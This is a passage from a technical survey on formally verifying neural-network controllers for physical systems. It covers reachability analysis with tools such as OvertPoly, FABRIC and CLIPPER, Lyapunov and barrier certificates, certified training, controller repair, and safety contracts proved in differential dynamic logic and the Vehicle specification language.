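OvertPoly is faster than OVERT's implementation but less precise. On the Unicycle benchmark, OvertPoly took 3,941 seconds and OVERT's implementation took 16,348, but OvertPoly's final set was about 60% larger. The difference was greater on Attitude Control, a model of a rotating aircraft with six state variables. OVERT's implementation took more than three hours when unrolled over three steps, while OvertPoly took less than three hours with twenty. At twenty steps, however, OvertPoly's sets were larger by several orders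 of magnitude and may be too loose to prove anything.

Even here, robustness verifiers can supply the limits l and u that the encoding needs for every neuron. Akinwande and colleagues tested CROWN for this purpose. On TORA, a benchmark in which a network steadies a cart through a rotating actuator, CROWN's tighter limits reduced the number of unstable ReLUs from 126 to 53, but total time fell by only 13%. Unicycle started with only five unstable ReLUs, and CROWN removed none of them.

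*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) reverses these roles, using α,β-CROWN to bound the plant cell by cell and a mixed-integer program to represent the networks exactly.

### Working from both ends

If looseness and computation both increase with the number of steps, it can help to take fewer steps from each end. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) compute most of the horizon forward from the starting states and the last few steps backward from the unsafe states. The system is safe if no forward set intersects the unsafe set and the last forward set does not intersect any backward set.

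The cart is unsafe when |x| > 1.2. Since its position halves at each step, only states with |x| > 2.4 can become unsafe in one step. The computed set [−0.75, 0.75] contains no such state, so the proof covers one more step without another forward calculation.

To prove that the system avoids the unsafe set, FABRIC over-approximates the backward sets so that they include every state that might lead there. Proving that the system reaches a goal instead requires an under-approximation, which contains only states that are certain to reach it. FABRIC computes this by proposing a box, often from sampled states, and accepting it only if a forward analysis confirms that every state in the box ends up in the goal.

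At first, a backward set is known only to lie somewhere in the whole operating region, so the bounds on the plant are very loose. FABRIC therefore repeats the calculation within each computed set to get a tighter one. On Attitude Control, this reduced the sets' volume by a factor of about 200.

How much time FABRIC saves over OvertPoly's forward analysis depends on how difficult the problem is. On Unicycle, FABRIC proved each property four to eight times as fast, taking only three of the 50 steps backward. But a single forward run can check both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each, so proving both was two to three times as fast. On Attitude Control, proving both took up to twice as long as with the forward analysis. On TORA, where the forward analysis takes just two or three seconds, the backward steps only added time.

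### How CLIPPER works

Mixed-integer programs limit all these tools to small networks and to activations that are piecewise linear. Akinwande and colleagues removed both restrictions in CLIPPER, which keeps OvertPoly's enclosures of the plant but bounds the unrolled graph by linear bound propagation. It proceeds as follows:

1. Build a polyhedral enclosure of each nonlinear term in the plant.
2. Relax each enclosure to one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, and insert them in the graph as a node beside the network's ReLUs.
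3. Propagate linear bounds through the whole graph. If they prove the property, stop.
4. Otherwise, search for a counterexample.
5. If there is none, split the problem in two and repeat from step 3 on each part.

The second step makes the two techniques compatible, because bound propagation cannot use an upper bound made of many facets. CLIPPER picks a slope for the upper bound, then raises the plane until it is on or above the stored upper value at every grid point. It builds the lower bound the same way, lowering a plane until it is on or below every stored lower value. Any slope gives a sound result, so CLIPPER can tune the slopes by gradient steps, as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

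For x² on [−1, 1] with grid points at −1, 0 and 1, the stored upper values are 1, 0 and 1, which form a V-shaped upper bound. The best single line above this bound is the constant 1, which is far too high at x = 0. If CLIPPER splits the range at zero, the line becomes −x on the left half and x on the right, which matches the V exactly.

CLIPPER can split on a neuron, as an ordinary verifier does, or on a state variable at any step. Splitting the starting state corresponds to the usual input splitting, but splitting an intermediate state has no counterpart when a network is checked alone. Suppose the car's heading at step 15 could be anywhere between 1 and 2 radians. CLIPPER can split the problem into runs where the heading at that step is below 1.5 and runs where it is above. In each part, the network's input and every plant term that uses the heading at step 15 have smaller ranges.

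If the split does not fall on a grid line, CLIPPER extends each part to the next line, so the parts overlap. It must also recompute the ranges for all later steps separately for each part, because reusing the old ranges would cancel much of the benefit of splitting.

CLIPPER uses the backward pass to estimate how strongly the current bound depends on each node, and splits where the dependence is greatest. It scores states and neurons on the same scale, but across the benchmarks from the annual competition for closed-loop tools, it never split on a neuron. The controllers are small, and most of the looseness in the bounds came from the plant. In the first pass on Unicycle, for example, only 7 of the network's 500 neurons were unstable.

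Akinwande and colleagues also applied CLIPPER to the braking system, whose network is much larger. It settled 1,116 of the 3,868 undecided cells, partly through a stopping-distance argument that needs no bounds on the network. It again chose no neuron splits, though the researchers expect the remaining cells to need them. CLIPPER's ability to choose between splitting the plant and splitting the network, one of the main ideas in its design, has therefore not yet been properly tested.

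CLIPPER uses concrete reachability by default. At each step it bounds every state variable from above and below and passes the resulting box to the next step. If the check fails at some step, it switches to symbolic reachability and propagates linear functions of the starting state and the disturbances up to that step. It still uses the boxes from the concrete run as the ranges over which it relaxes the plant.

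### What the two new parts contribute

Two ablations, experiments that change only one component, test the effects of the relaxation and the splitting. The first compares relaxations on Unicycle at step 15. CLIPPER relaxes x₄·cos x₃ as a whole, while α,β-CROWN would relax the cosine and the product separately and combine the results. Both runs used 50 gradient steps and no splitting. CLIPPER's relaxation took 12.4 seconds and gave a set of volume 4.07 × 10⁻⁶, while CROWN's relaxations took 88.0 seconds and gave 1.21 × 10⁻⁶. A third version, which used OVERT's bounds for the separate pieces, gave almost the same results as CROWN's.

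CLIPPER's relaxation was seven times as fast but about 3.4 times looser by volume, which in four dimensions makes each side of the box about 35% longer on average. This trade-off seems worthwhile if the time saved goes into splitting, but the experiment fixed the number of gradient steps rather than the time, so it does not show which relaxation proves more per hour.

The second ablation compared splitting states at any step with splitting only the starting state. Each version stopped when it had 96 pieces.

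| Benchmark | Splits allowed | Time (seconds) | Final volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | any step | 107.9 | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Unicycle | starting state only | 86.1 | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Attitude Control | any step | 2,619 | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attitude Control | starting state only | 2,272 | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ |

Inner splits reduced the volume of the final set by a factor of 1.4 on Unicycle and 1.7 on Attitude Control, but took 25% and 15% more time. Each side of the box became only 8% or 9% shorter. That can decide a close case, but it is a modest gain for the added complexity, and the version that splits only the starting state could have used the extra time to split further.

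### Boxes and time steps

Joint bounding has two drawbacks that better splitting does not remove. The first is that CLIPPER reports every reachable set as an axis-aligned box, so it loses precision whenever the true set rotates, as it does when a car changes its heading. More splitting compensates for this but takes time. Akinwande and colleagues describe the box shape as the tool's main limitation and the likely reason that CORA, whose polynomial zonotopes can rotate with the set, produced better results on the benchmarks with steered vehicles.

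The graph also needs a formula for the next state, but most physical plants obey differential equations. OvertPoly, FABRIC and CLIPPER work in discrete time, and CLIPPER's benchmarks use forward Euler integration, which assumes that the plant's rate of change stays constant throughout a step. For a plant that obeys dx/dt = x and starts at 1, one step of 0.1 seconds gives 1.1, but the true value is about 1.105. The proof covers the Euler value, but not the true value or the states the plant passes through between steps.

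## Using the verifier to check a stability or safety certificate

Following a system through time becomes harder with every step, and most reachability proofs stop at a fixed horizon. A certificate avoids this because it requires a proof about only one step. It is a function that assigns a number to every state, together with an inequality between the number now and the number one step later. If the inequality holds at every state in a suitable region, it holds again after each step, so the conclusion covers all future time. The proof then reduces to one inequality over a box, which is the kind of property a robustness verifier checks.

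### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Write π for the controller, f for the plant and g(x) = f(x, π(x)) for one step of the closed loop. Let x* be the target, a state that the system never leaves once it is there. A Lyapunov function V works like a store of energy that the controller keeps draining. It has to satisfy

V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 at every other state, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 that sets the slowest permitted rate of decrease. After t steps V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so it tends to zero and the state tends to the target. This proves stability.

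For the cart, V(x) = x² works. The closed loop halves the state, so

V(g(x)) − V(x) = x²/4 − x² = −0.75x²,

and the condition holds for any κ up to 0.75. Since x² never grows, a cart that starts with |x| ≤ 1 never gets beyond 1, and the track ends at 1.2. The same function therefore proves the cart safe at every horizon.

Stability does not guarantee safety, because a path that ends at the target can pass through an unsafe state on the way. A Lyapunov function proves safety only for starting states inside a sublevel set, {x : V(x) ≤ c}, that contains no unsafe state.

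A barrier function h addresses safety directly. It is positive or zero on a set of safe states and negative outside. In continuous time, Li and colleagues state the condition as

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −α·h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0,

for some α > 0, where f now gives the state's velocity. The left side is the rate at which h changes as the system moves. Well inside the safe set h may fall, but the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero at the edge, so h never becomes negative. If the cart steers continuously with velocity −x/2, then h(x) = 1.44 − x² changes at the rate (−2x)(−x/2) = x², which is never negative, and the cart stays on the track forever. The barrier function does not prove that the cart reaches the mark. On the other hand it needs no target, so it also suits a drone that patrols in circles and never settles anywhere.

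A *control* barrier function requires only that some permitted action satisfies the inequality at each state. When the action enters the plant's equation linearly, the best action is always at a corner of the set of permitted actions, so the verifier only has to compare the corners. This shows that a safe action exists at every state in the verified region, but not that the network chooses it.

### The trouble at the target

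V cannot strictly decrease at the target, because it is zero both before and after the step. Over-approximation also makes it hard to prove the weaker claim that V never increases.

Suppose the verifier splits [0, 1] by repeated halving and has reached a piece [0, w]. Both neurons are stable there, so the bounds on the network are exact and only the squares need relaxing. The engine puts a straight line above (x/2)² and another below x². The best choice of lines gives

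V(g(x)) − V(x) ≤ w²/64.

The true change is never above zero, but this bound is positive for every w, so the check fails on the piece that touches the target no matter how many times the verifier splits it. The same method works on the pieces further out. On [w, 2w], for example, it gives a bound of −0.75w².

One remedy is a tolerance. If the verifier accepts any change below 10⁻⁶, the piece at the target passes once w is 1/128, and eight pieces on each side of zero complete the proof. But a tolerance by itself would let V rise by nearly 10⁻⁶ at every step, and over unlimited time such increases could add up to anything. The example code of Li and colleagues avoids this by checking

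V(g(x)) − V(x) + κ·V(x) < ε,

with κ = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁶. Far from the target, the κ term forces a real decrease that outweighs the tolerance. The two balance at V = ε/κ = 10⁻⁵, which for the cart means |x| of about 0.003. The proof brings the cart to within about 3 thousandths of the mark and keeps it there. It does not show that the cart ever settles.

The other remedy is to leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, {x : V(x) < c₁}, and require V to decrease only outside it. The proof then doesn't show whether a state inside the neighbourhood converges, circles the target or comes to rest slightly to one side. In continuous time the state still cannot leave, because V is decreasing at the edge. In discrete time a step can jump over the edge, so the verifier must also check where steps from inside the neighbourhood can land.

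The gap is harmless for many machines, such as a drone that hovers a millimetre from its target. It matters more if the neighbourhood is large or if the engineer gets it wrong.

### Verifying a region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the system converges to the target. A verifier can certify part of it. Checking that V decreases everywhere in a box B is not enough, because the next state may lie outside B, where the decrease has not been checked. If V decreases everywhere in one of its level sets, the state stays inside that set. But the verifier accepts boxes as input, and a level set usually has a curved boundary that depends on V.

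Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, solved this by moving the level set into the property. They choose a level ρ and ask the verifier to prove, for every x in B, that

V(x) ≥ ρ, or else V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) and g(x) ∈ B.

States with V(x) ≥ ρ pass the check automatically. From any other state in B, the next state is also in B and has a smaller V. Its V is therefore still below ρ, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. The certified region is the part of B where V is below ρ.

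Li and colleagues describe how to run the check in α,β-CROWN. The user writes one computation graph in which x feeds the controller, x and the action feed the plant, and V is applied to both x and the next state. The graph outputs the quantities in the condition. To handle the "or", the verifier computes bounds on both alternatives and discards a piece of the box as soon as either bound proves that its alternative holds throughout that piece. Pieces near the corners of the box usually pass because V is large there, and pieces near the middle usually pass because V decreases from x to the next state.

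V needs no check for positivity if its formula guarantees it. Yang and colleagues use either a quadratic function or

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is a neural network, R is a matrix that training adjusts, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. The first term is zero at the target and never negative. The second is positive everywhere else. They build the controller in a similar way, subtracting its own output at the target so that it gives exactly the right action there.

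The largest provable ρ is found by trial and error, with a full verification run for each value tried. The search raises ρ from an initial value until the proof fails, or lowers it until the proof succeeds, and then bisects between the last two values.

Earlier methods required V to decrease everywhere in the box and then certified the largest level set that fits inside. Yang and colleagues show how much of the box this can leave uncertified, using the example of a point in the plane that moves a tenth of the way to the target at each step. With V equal to the squared distance and a square box, the earlier methods certify only the circle that touches the sides, which covers 79% of the square, while the new one certifies the full square. In six dimensions, the corresponding ball would fill about 8% of its box.

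The old requirement can also be impossible to meet. In a 2D quadrotor model with six state variables, a gradient search kept finding states in the box where V rose, however long training went on. The old requirement was that V decrease everywhere in the box, but a box that large need not lie inside the region that V can certify.

### Continuous time and disturbances

For a plant described by differential equations, "V after one step" becomes the rate of change ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)). The verifier needs bounds on the gradient of V, which may itself be a neural network. Li and colleagues extend the graph with extra nodes that compute the gradient by the chain rule, as automatic differentiation does, and the engine bounds these nodes like any others. (For several outputs, the table of all such derivatives is the Jacobian.) The verifier then checks two conditions:

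- Wherever V lies between c₁ and c₂, its rate of change is at most −κV.
- On every face of the box where V is at most c₂, the velocity does not point out of the box.

Together they prove that every path starting in the part of the box where V ≤ c₂ enters the small set V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. This avoids the error of Euler steps but, like immrax, assumes that the controller acts continuously, without sample-and-hold.

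Disturbances fit in with little extra work. The verifier treats the disturbance w as another input and checks that V(f(x, π(x), w)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ is a function that limits how much a disturbance can add. If ψ(w) never exceeds ν, any level set at or above ν/κ that stays in the box traps the state. Suppose something pushes the cart by up to 0.1 at each step. Then

(x/2 + w)² ≤ x²/2 + 2w²,

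so κ = 0.5 and ν = 0.02, and the cart ends up with x² at most about 0.04, or within 0.2 of the mark. This is as good as the exact answer, since a steady push of 0.1 would hold the cart at 0.2.

### What verifiers have proved

Yang and colleagues trained small controllers, with two to four layers of eight neurons, and verified them with α,β-CROWN.

| System | State variables | Half-width of the box in each variable | Verification time |
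|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 12, 12 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 3, 3 | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 1.26, 1.26, 0.31, 0.31 | 94 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.57, 4, 4, 3 | 1.1 hours |
| 2D quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 0.1, 0.63, 0.2, 0.63, 0.05, 0.31, 0.1, 0.31 | 8.9 hours |

In the two systems with limited sensors, a second network estimates the state from the readings. The estimation error is added to the state, which doubles the number of variables. The certified region is only part of each box, and the lidar quadrotor's box is itself small, allowing the height to differ from the target by at most 0.1 metres. Even with this small box, verification over eight variables took nearly nine hours. Yang and colleagues say the number of variables is the main remaining limit.

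They also ran α,β-CROWN on controllers that an earlier project had trained and verified by mixed-integer programming. The two methods were about equally fast on the two-variable systems. On a four-variable system, a cart that balances a pole, α,β-CROWN took 129 seconds and mixed-integer programming took 448. On a six-variable model of an aircraft that takes off vertically, they took 217 and 1,935 seconds.

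In the last comparison, the excluded neighbourhood was much larger than intended. The older project meant to leave out only states in which all six variables are below 0.1 in size, about one millionth of the box. Its code left out every state in which *any* of them is below 0.1, which is 47% of the box and includes every state in which the aircraft is almost level. The verifier's result was correct for the states it checked, but the code had left out many that should have been checked. Yang and colleagues found the mistake and kept the faulty region in their test so that the times would be comparable. With the corrected code, they could not get the training to succeed on this aircraft.

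Two older families of methods check the same inequalities. SMT solvers (satisfiability modulo theories) search for a state that violates a logical formula. dReal, the best-known one for nonlinear arithmetic, accepts a very wide range of functions, though it too works up to a tolerance. According to Yang and colleagues, projects that relied on such solvers handled two-variable systems but struggled with more variables, because general solvers make little use of a network's layered structure. Sum-of-squares methods write a polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that it is never negative. On the cart this takes one line, since the decrease 0.75x² is already a square. The proof also holds at x = 0, so there is no tolerance and no gap at the target. But the functions have to be polynomials, which rules out ReLU networks and lidar readings that cut off at five metres.

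These comparisons favour bound propagation, but they are weaker evidence than the comparisons with mixed-integer programming because Yang and colleagues did not time SMT or sum-of-squares tools on their own systems. Sum-of-squares may well remain the better choice for a small plant with polynomial equations and a simple controller.

The 2025 competition had a benchmark for each kind of certificate. In the Lyapunov benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, the tool had to prove that V falls everywhere in a randomly chosen ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂ around the target of a 2D quadrotor. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, proving 68 and refuting 12. No other tool has a result there, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, so the result shows that the task is feasible but not how well other tools would do. The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network,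 so that tools that cannot handle sines and cosines can attempt it.

The safety benchmark, cersyve, is more informative because six tools have results on it. Each problem combines a plant of two to six variables, a controller and a learned certificate in one network. The tool has to prove, over the entire state space, that the certificate's safe set contains no forbidden state and that the system never leaves that set. Out of 12 problems, α,β-CROWN proved six and refuted six. NeuralSAT and PyRAT also refuted six, but NeuralSAT proved only four and PyRAT two. CORA proved six and refuted five, but gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NNV and SobolBox proved none. Finding a flaw in a certificate was evidently much easier than proving a good one correct.

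### Training the certificate with the controller

For the cart, x² was an easy guess, but in general nobody knows a suitable V in advance, and natural guesses fail. In Mountain Car, for example, any V that measures distance to the goal rises at first, because the car has to back away from the goal before it can reach it. A controller trained only for performance may also have a certificate that is too complicated for a verifier to check. Researchers therefore usually train V and the controller together, adjusting each to suit the other.

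The common method, counterexample-guided synthesis, alternates between finding states that violate the condition and adjusting both networks until those states satisfy it. Early versions called an SMT or mixed-integer solver in every round. Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with a gradient search on a GPU, which finds many violations quickly but can miss some. Missed violations do not invalidate the proof, because a sound verifier checks the final result. They also penalise large weights, which makes the networks less steep and so easier to bound, and start with a small box that they enlarge during training.

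Choosing where to search becomes difficult as the number of variables rises. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) points out that the region of attraction comes to fill a vanishingly small share of any box around it, so almost all randomly drawn states fall outside it. Its method steers the samples with gradient steps and enlarges the training box as the region grows.

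A network that passes a search for counterexamples can still be hard to verify, because the engine's bounds may be too loose to prove the condition even if it holds everywhere. Certified training addresses this by including the bounds in the training objective. Gradient descent can optimize the bounds because they come from ordinary matrix operations and change smoothly enough with the weights.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, 2024) applied the idea to whole regions. The training data are boxes that cover the region of interest. For each box, the engine computes the worst violation that its bounds allow, and training reduces the average across boxes. If a box remains hard to verify, the method splits it in two, as the verifier would later. The final verification can start from the resulting boxes. Shi reports larger certified regions and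 faster verification, and Li and colleagues report a fivefold gain for the 2D quadrotor over a counterexample-trained model.

The drawback is that the verifier's limits constrain the design. A controller with small weights and a simple certificate may perform worse than one trained without these constraints, and an engineer who has to certify an existing controller cannot use these methods without changing it.

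### Repairing a controller that fails

Retraining changes a network everywhere, so fixing one failure can cause another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that changes the controller only where a failed proof shows that it needs changing. ReachECO starts from a failed reachability analysis rather than a failed Lyapunov or barrier condition, but it can produce the same kind of result, a set of states that the system never leaves.

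The controllers are of a special type that divides the state space into a finite number of cells and takes one fixed action in each. The analysis therefore needs no bounding engine for the controller. ReachECO works as follows:

1. Compute the reachable boxes step by step until one of them leads to an unsafe state.
2. Look for another action in that box from which a safe continuation exists.
3. If there is none, the mistake happened earlier. Go back one step and look for an action that stays safe for one step longer.
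4. Combine the changes from all failures, using a constraint solver to make sure that each cell still has only one action.
5. Resume the reachability analysis from the first step that the changes affect.

The third step matters because a crash often results from an earlier action rather than the last one. A car that is already too close and too fast will crash whatever it does next. ReachECO records such states as it finds them and treats them as unsafe from then on.

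In a cruise-control task with a slower car ahead, Kresse and colleagues repaired five controllers and proved each safe for unlimited time. The proofs covered about 96% of the starting states from which braking could still prevent a collision. With only the collision states given and full braking as the only alternative action, verification and repair took 19 seconds on average and changed the action in 12.6% of cases. Every controller retrained with a rival method still had collisions in simulation.

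When the hopeless states were known in advance, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed 8.2% of the controller's behaviour. Fine-tuning on the failures also led to a proof, but it took 25 seconds and changed 96.9% of the behaviour. On a smaller version of the task, recording hopeless states reduced the average time from 163 seconds to 29.

These systems have few variables, and the search for safe continuations takes a lot of computation when the fatal mistake comes many steps before the crash. The method also depends on the division into cells, and an ordinary ReLU network has no cell whose action can be changed without affecting its neighbours.

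### When no certificate turns up

A failed search for a certificate is arguably no evidence about the controller. Suppose the cart overshot the mark at each step, with x⁺ = −x/2, and an engineer proposed V(x) = x² for positive x and 9x² for negative x. From x = 1 the cart moves to −0.5, and V rises from 1 to 2.25. The verifier correctly returns "falsified", yet the cart is as safe as before, and V(x) = x² would prove it. The counterexample shows only that the proposed V fails, whereas a counterexample from a search over the whole closed loop is an actual run that ends in a crash.

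Zubov's theorem describes a Lyapunov function whose level set is exactly the region of attraction. A stable system therefore has a certificate, and if an attempt to prove stability fails, the search missed the certificate, the chosen form of V could not express it, or the bounds were too loose. Better training and tighter bounds can make all three problems less likely. But the theorem does not guarantee that the function is simple enough for a small network to represent or for a verifier to check in a few hours.

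While the controller can still be changed, a designer doesn't need to decide whether every candidate is safe. Training can adjust the controller until a certificate is found, discarding the versions without one, even though some of them may have been safe. The objection still applies to a controller already in service. In that case, the engineer does better to simulate from the states where V rose, or to run a reachability analysis from them, since either can show whether anything bad follows.

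One of the repairs by Kresse and colleagues shows that designers can fix a possible violation without knowing whether it is real. Their controller for a simple car caused no violation in 1,000 simulated runs, but the reachability analysis could not rule one out after three steps. Simulated runs almost never visited several of the suspect regions, so the danger may have been rare or nonexistent. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded.

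## Proving the system safe once and leaving the network one condition to meet

The methods in the previous section usually search for a certificate and a controller together, and the verifier checks an inequality that involves both. Engineers can instead do most of the proof before any network exists. They choose a condition on the controller, called a network contract, and prove that every controller that meets it keeps the system safe forever. The verifier then only has to check that a particular network meets the contract.

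Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, write the two halves as

ψ(N) and, for every f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

Here ψ is the contract, N the network, S the software around it, W the physical world and Φ the safety property. As in Komendantskaya's three-part division, one half of the proof holds for every function f, not only N, so it remains valid after N is retrained.

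### A contract for the cart

For the cart, the contract can be

|x + f(x)| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1.

The proof is by induction. The cart starts with |x| ≤ 1. If |x| ≤ 1 holds after some number of steps, the next state is x + f(x), and the contract guarantees that |x + f(x)| ≤ 1. The cart therefore stays within 1 of the mark at every step, so it never reaches the end of the track at 1.2.

We still need to check that N meets the contract, which takes one query. The linear bounds from earlier sections already gave |x + N(x)| ≤ 0.75 without splitting.

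Many different controllers meet the contract, including one that does nothing and f(x) = −2x, which moves the cart back and forth across the mark forever. A designer can train the network for speed or comfort, as long as the network still meets the contract.

Some safe controllers break this contract, such as one that moves the cart from 1 to 1.1 and then straight back to the mark. Replacing both 1s in the contract with 1.2 would permit the first move. But the network would then also have to behave well between 1 and 1.2, a range its training may never have covered, so the wider contract is not necessarily easier to meet. As with a certificate, a failed query rules out the proposed condition without settling whether the system is safe.

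### Control envelopes

For most physical systems, the second half of the proof involves differential equations. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) do that half in differential dynamic logic (dL), a logic for programs that can contain differential equations as well as ordinary instructions. Their method, VerSAILLE, takes existing dL proofs that conventional control strategies are safe and reuses them for neural networks.

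Their running example is cruise control behind a car that drives at constant speed. Let p be the gap between the cars and c the speed at which it closes. Full braking reduces c at a rate B, so the following car needs a distance of c²/(2B) to stop closing in. It can still avoid a collision as long as

p > c²/(2B).

Full braking preserves this condition. The gap shrinks at rate c and c falls at rate B, so the rate of change of 2Bp − c² is −2Bc + 2cB = 0. The calculation uses the equations of motion without solving them, so dL can use the same method for plants whose equations have no closed-form solution.

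Next comes a control envelope, a strategy that lists all the permitted actions in each state without choosing among them. The controller decides at least once every T seconds. It may always brake fully. It may choose another acceleration a if the car could still stop in time after T seconds of it:

p − cT − aT²/2 > (c + aT)²/(2B).

A further condition excludes a collision during those T seconds. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, then proves the statement

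start condition → [(envelope; motion)*] p > 0.

The star stands for any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". T limits the time between decisions, but the trip can be any length.

VerSAILLE derives the contract using ModelPlex, a method originally designed to monitor controllers while they run. ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that is true exactly when the envelope permits an action in a given state. The verifier then looks for a state that satisfies the invariant and in which the network outputs a forbidden action. The central theorem of Teuber and colleagues is that if a sound verifier reports that no such state exists, the safety statement also holds with the network in place of the envelope.

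The proof is again by induction. In any state that satisfies the invariant, the network's action is one the envelope allows. The envelope's system could therefore reach the same next state, so that state also satisfies the invariant. To express this argument in dL, Teuber and colleagues define a "nondeterministic mirror", a dL program that behaves exactly like the network. They prove that a mirror exists for every network in a broad class, including those with sigmoids, so users don't have to load thousands of weights into KeYmaera X.

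An "infinite-time safety" result may still cover only a limited range of values. A network is trained only on some range of inputs, so the method lets the user add limits, such as a gap between 0 and 100. It adds a test to the plant that discards any run in which a value leaves its range. The theorem covers a trip of any length within those limits, but it no longer applies if the car ahead pulls away to a gap of 101.

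### Nonlinear contracts and linear verifiers

The cruise-control contract contains squares and a tangle of "and" and "or", whereas the verifiers available to Teuber and colleagues took linear conditions in a fixed layout. Their own tool, N³V, bridges the difference with an algorithm called Mosaic:

1. Enclose each nonlinear term between piecewise-linear bounds, using OVERT.
2. Divide the input space into regions that do not overlap, and collect all the forbidden outputs for each region in one linear query.
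3. Run a linear verifier, nnenum, on each query and have it list every region of inputs that contains a violation. On each of these regions the ReLU network is a single linear function.
4. Substitute that linear function for the network and check the original nonlinear contract with an SMT solver. If the solver finds no violation, the alarm came from the approximation, and N³V discards the region.

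The last step makes the method complete for ReLU networks and polynomial contracts. It is practical because the solver's problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs, however many neurons there are. On one cruise-control network, N³V used this step to discard 1,889 regions.

The second step avoids a combinatorial explosion. For one of the aircraft networks described below, the contract allowed up to 39 trillion combinations of linear conditions, which Mosaic reduced to about 19,000 queries.

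Teuber and colleagues gave two versions of the cruise-control problem to six general SMT solvers, with a limit of 12 hours. None settled either version, while N³V settled them in 87 and 124 seconds.

### Cars, aircraft and an airship

The first of those versions involved a network with four layers of 64 neurons, which N³V found unsafe. The network chose forbidden actions for about 3% of inputs, and simulations that started from those inputs ended in crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it, starting about 13% of the training runs inside the regions that N³V had listed. After two rounds of retraining, the network met the contract everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with a small relative speed, where a backup controller could brake. They did not have to change the dL proof.

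The aircraft study used networks for vertical collision avoidance, which give a pilot advisories to climb or descend (the ACAS Xu networks in earlier sections give turn advisories). There is a separate network for each previous advisory, and each network has six layers of 45 neurons. The envelope and its invariant came from a dL proof that Jeannin and colleagues published years earlier. Teuber and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flies level, and they ignored "clear of conflict" advisories, as earlier work had done.

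Two of the eight networks met the contract, those for the previous advisories "do not climb" and "do not descend". The proofs took 21 and 17 minutes. The other six failed. N³V took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per network to list all the regions with violations, and found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions in each. In one case, the pilot has been told to climb, the network changes the advisory to a descent, and six seconds later the aircraft are too close. The two proofs depend on assuming level flight, because a partial search without that assumption found failures for those networks too.

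In the third study, an airship had to steer round obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, the network flew for 30,000 time steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulated gusts were uniformly random, and the sequences that cause trouble almost never arise that way. The dL contract covers every sequence of gusts within the limits, including the unlikely ones.

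The largest networks that N³V verified over a whole operating region had 270 ReLUs.

### From metres to network inputs

KeYmaera X checks one half of a VerSAILLE proof and N³V checks the other. Daggitt and colleagues point out that the step joining them exists only on paper, so no program confirms that both halves use the same contract. Mistakes are easy to make in this step because the two halves normally express the same quantities on different scales. The safety proof is in metres, while the network takes inputs that its developers have rescaled to make training easier.

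*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2024) addresses this form of the embedding gap with a specification language of the same name. The paper's example is a car on a straight road six metres wide, in a crosswind that changes by at most 1 per time step. A sensor measures the car's sideways position to within 0.25 metres. The controller receives the latest reading, s₁, and the previous one, s₀, and changes the car's sideways velocity by f(s₁, s₀).

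We can work out the contract by hand. Suppose the last two positions were p₀ and p₁. With no new command and no change in the wind, the car would move by p₁ − p₀ again and arrive at 2p₁ − p₀. The next position is therefore

2p₁ − p₀ + f(s₁, s₀) + (change in wind).

The controller has readings instead of positions, and 2s₁ − s₀ can differ from 2p₁ − p₀ by up to 0.75. The wind can add 1. The edge of the road is 3 metres from the centre, which leaves 3 − 1 − 0.75 = 1.25 for the rest:

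|f(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀| < 1.25 whenever |s₁| ≤ 3.25 and |s₀| ≤ 3.25.

If the last two positions were on the road, then both readings are within 3.25 and the next position is on the road too. The full induction, carried out in the proof assistant Agda, shows that the car never leaves the road.

The network, however, reads (s + 4)/8 in place of s. In its own inputs z₁ and z₀, the limits of ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625, and the contract becomes

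|y + 16z₁ − 8z₀ − 4| < 1.25,

where y is the output. If the developers later rescale readings from [−5, 5] instead of [−4, 4], this formula is wrong, though it looks just as plausible as before.

In Vehicle, the engineer writes the contract once, in metres, along with the rescaling. The compiler derives the queries for the verifier Marabou and translates any counterexample back into metres. It also uses the same text to generate both Agda code for the safety proof and a loss function that penalises violations during training. Without such a tool, engineers usually write the property out three times and trust that the versions agree.

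Vehicle records Marabou's result together with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. The Agda code uses this record instead of containing the network or a proof about it, because the largest networks that anyone had verified entirely inside a proof assistant had only a few hundred neurons. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches, and the Agda proof fails until Marabou has checked the new version.

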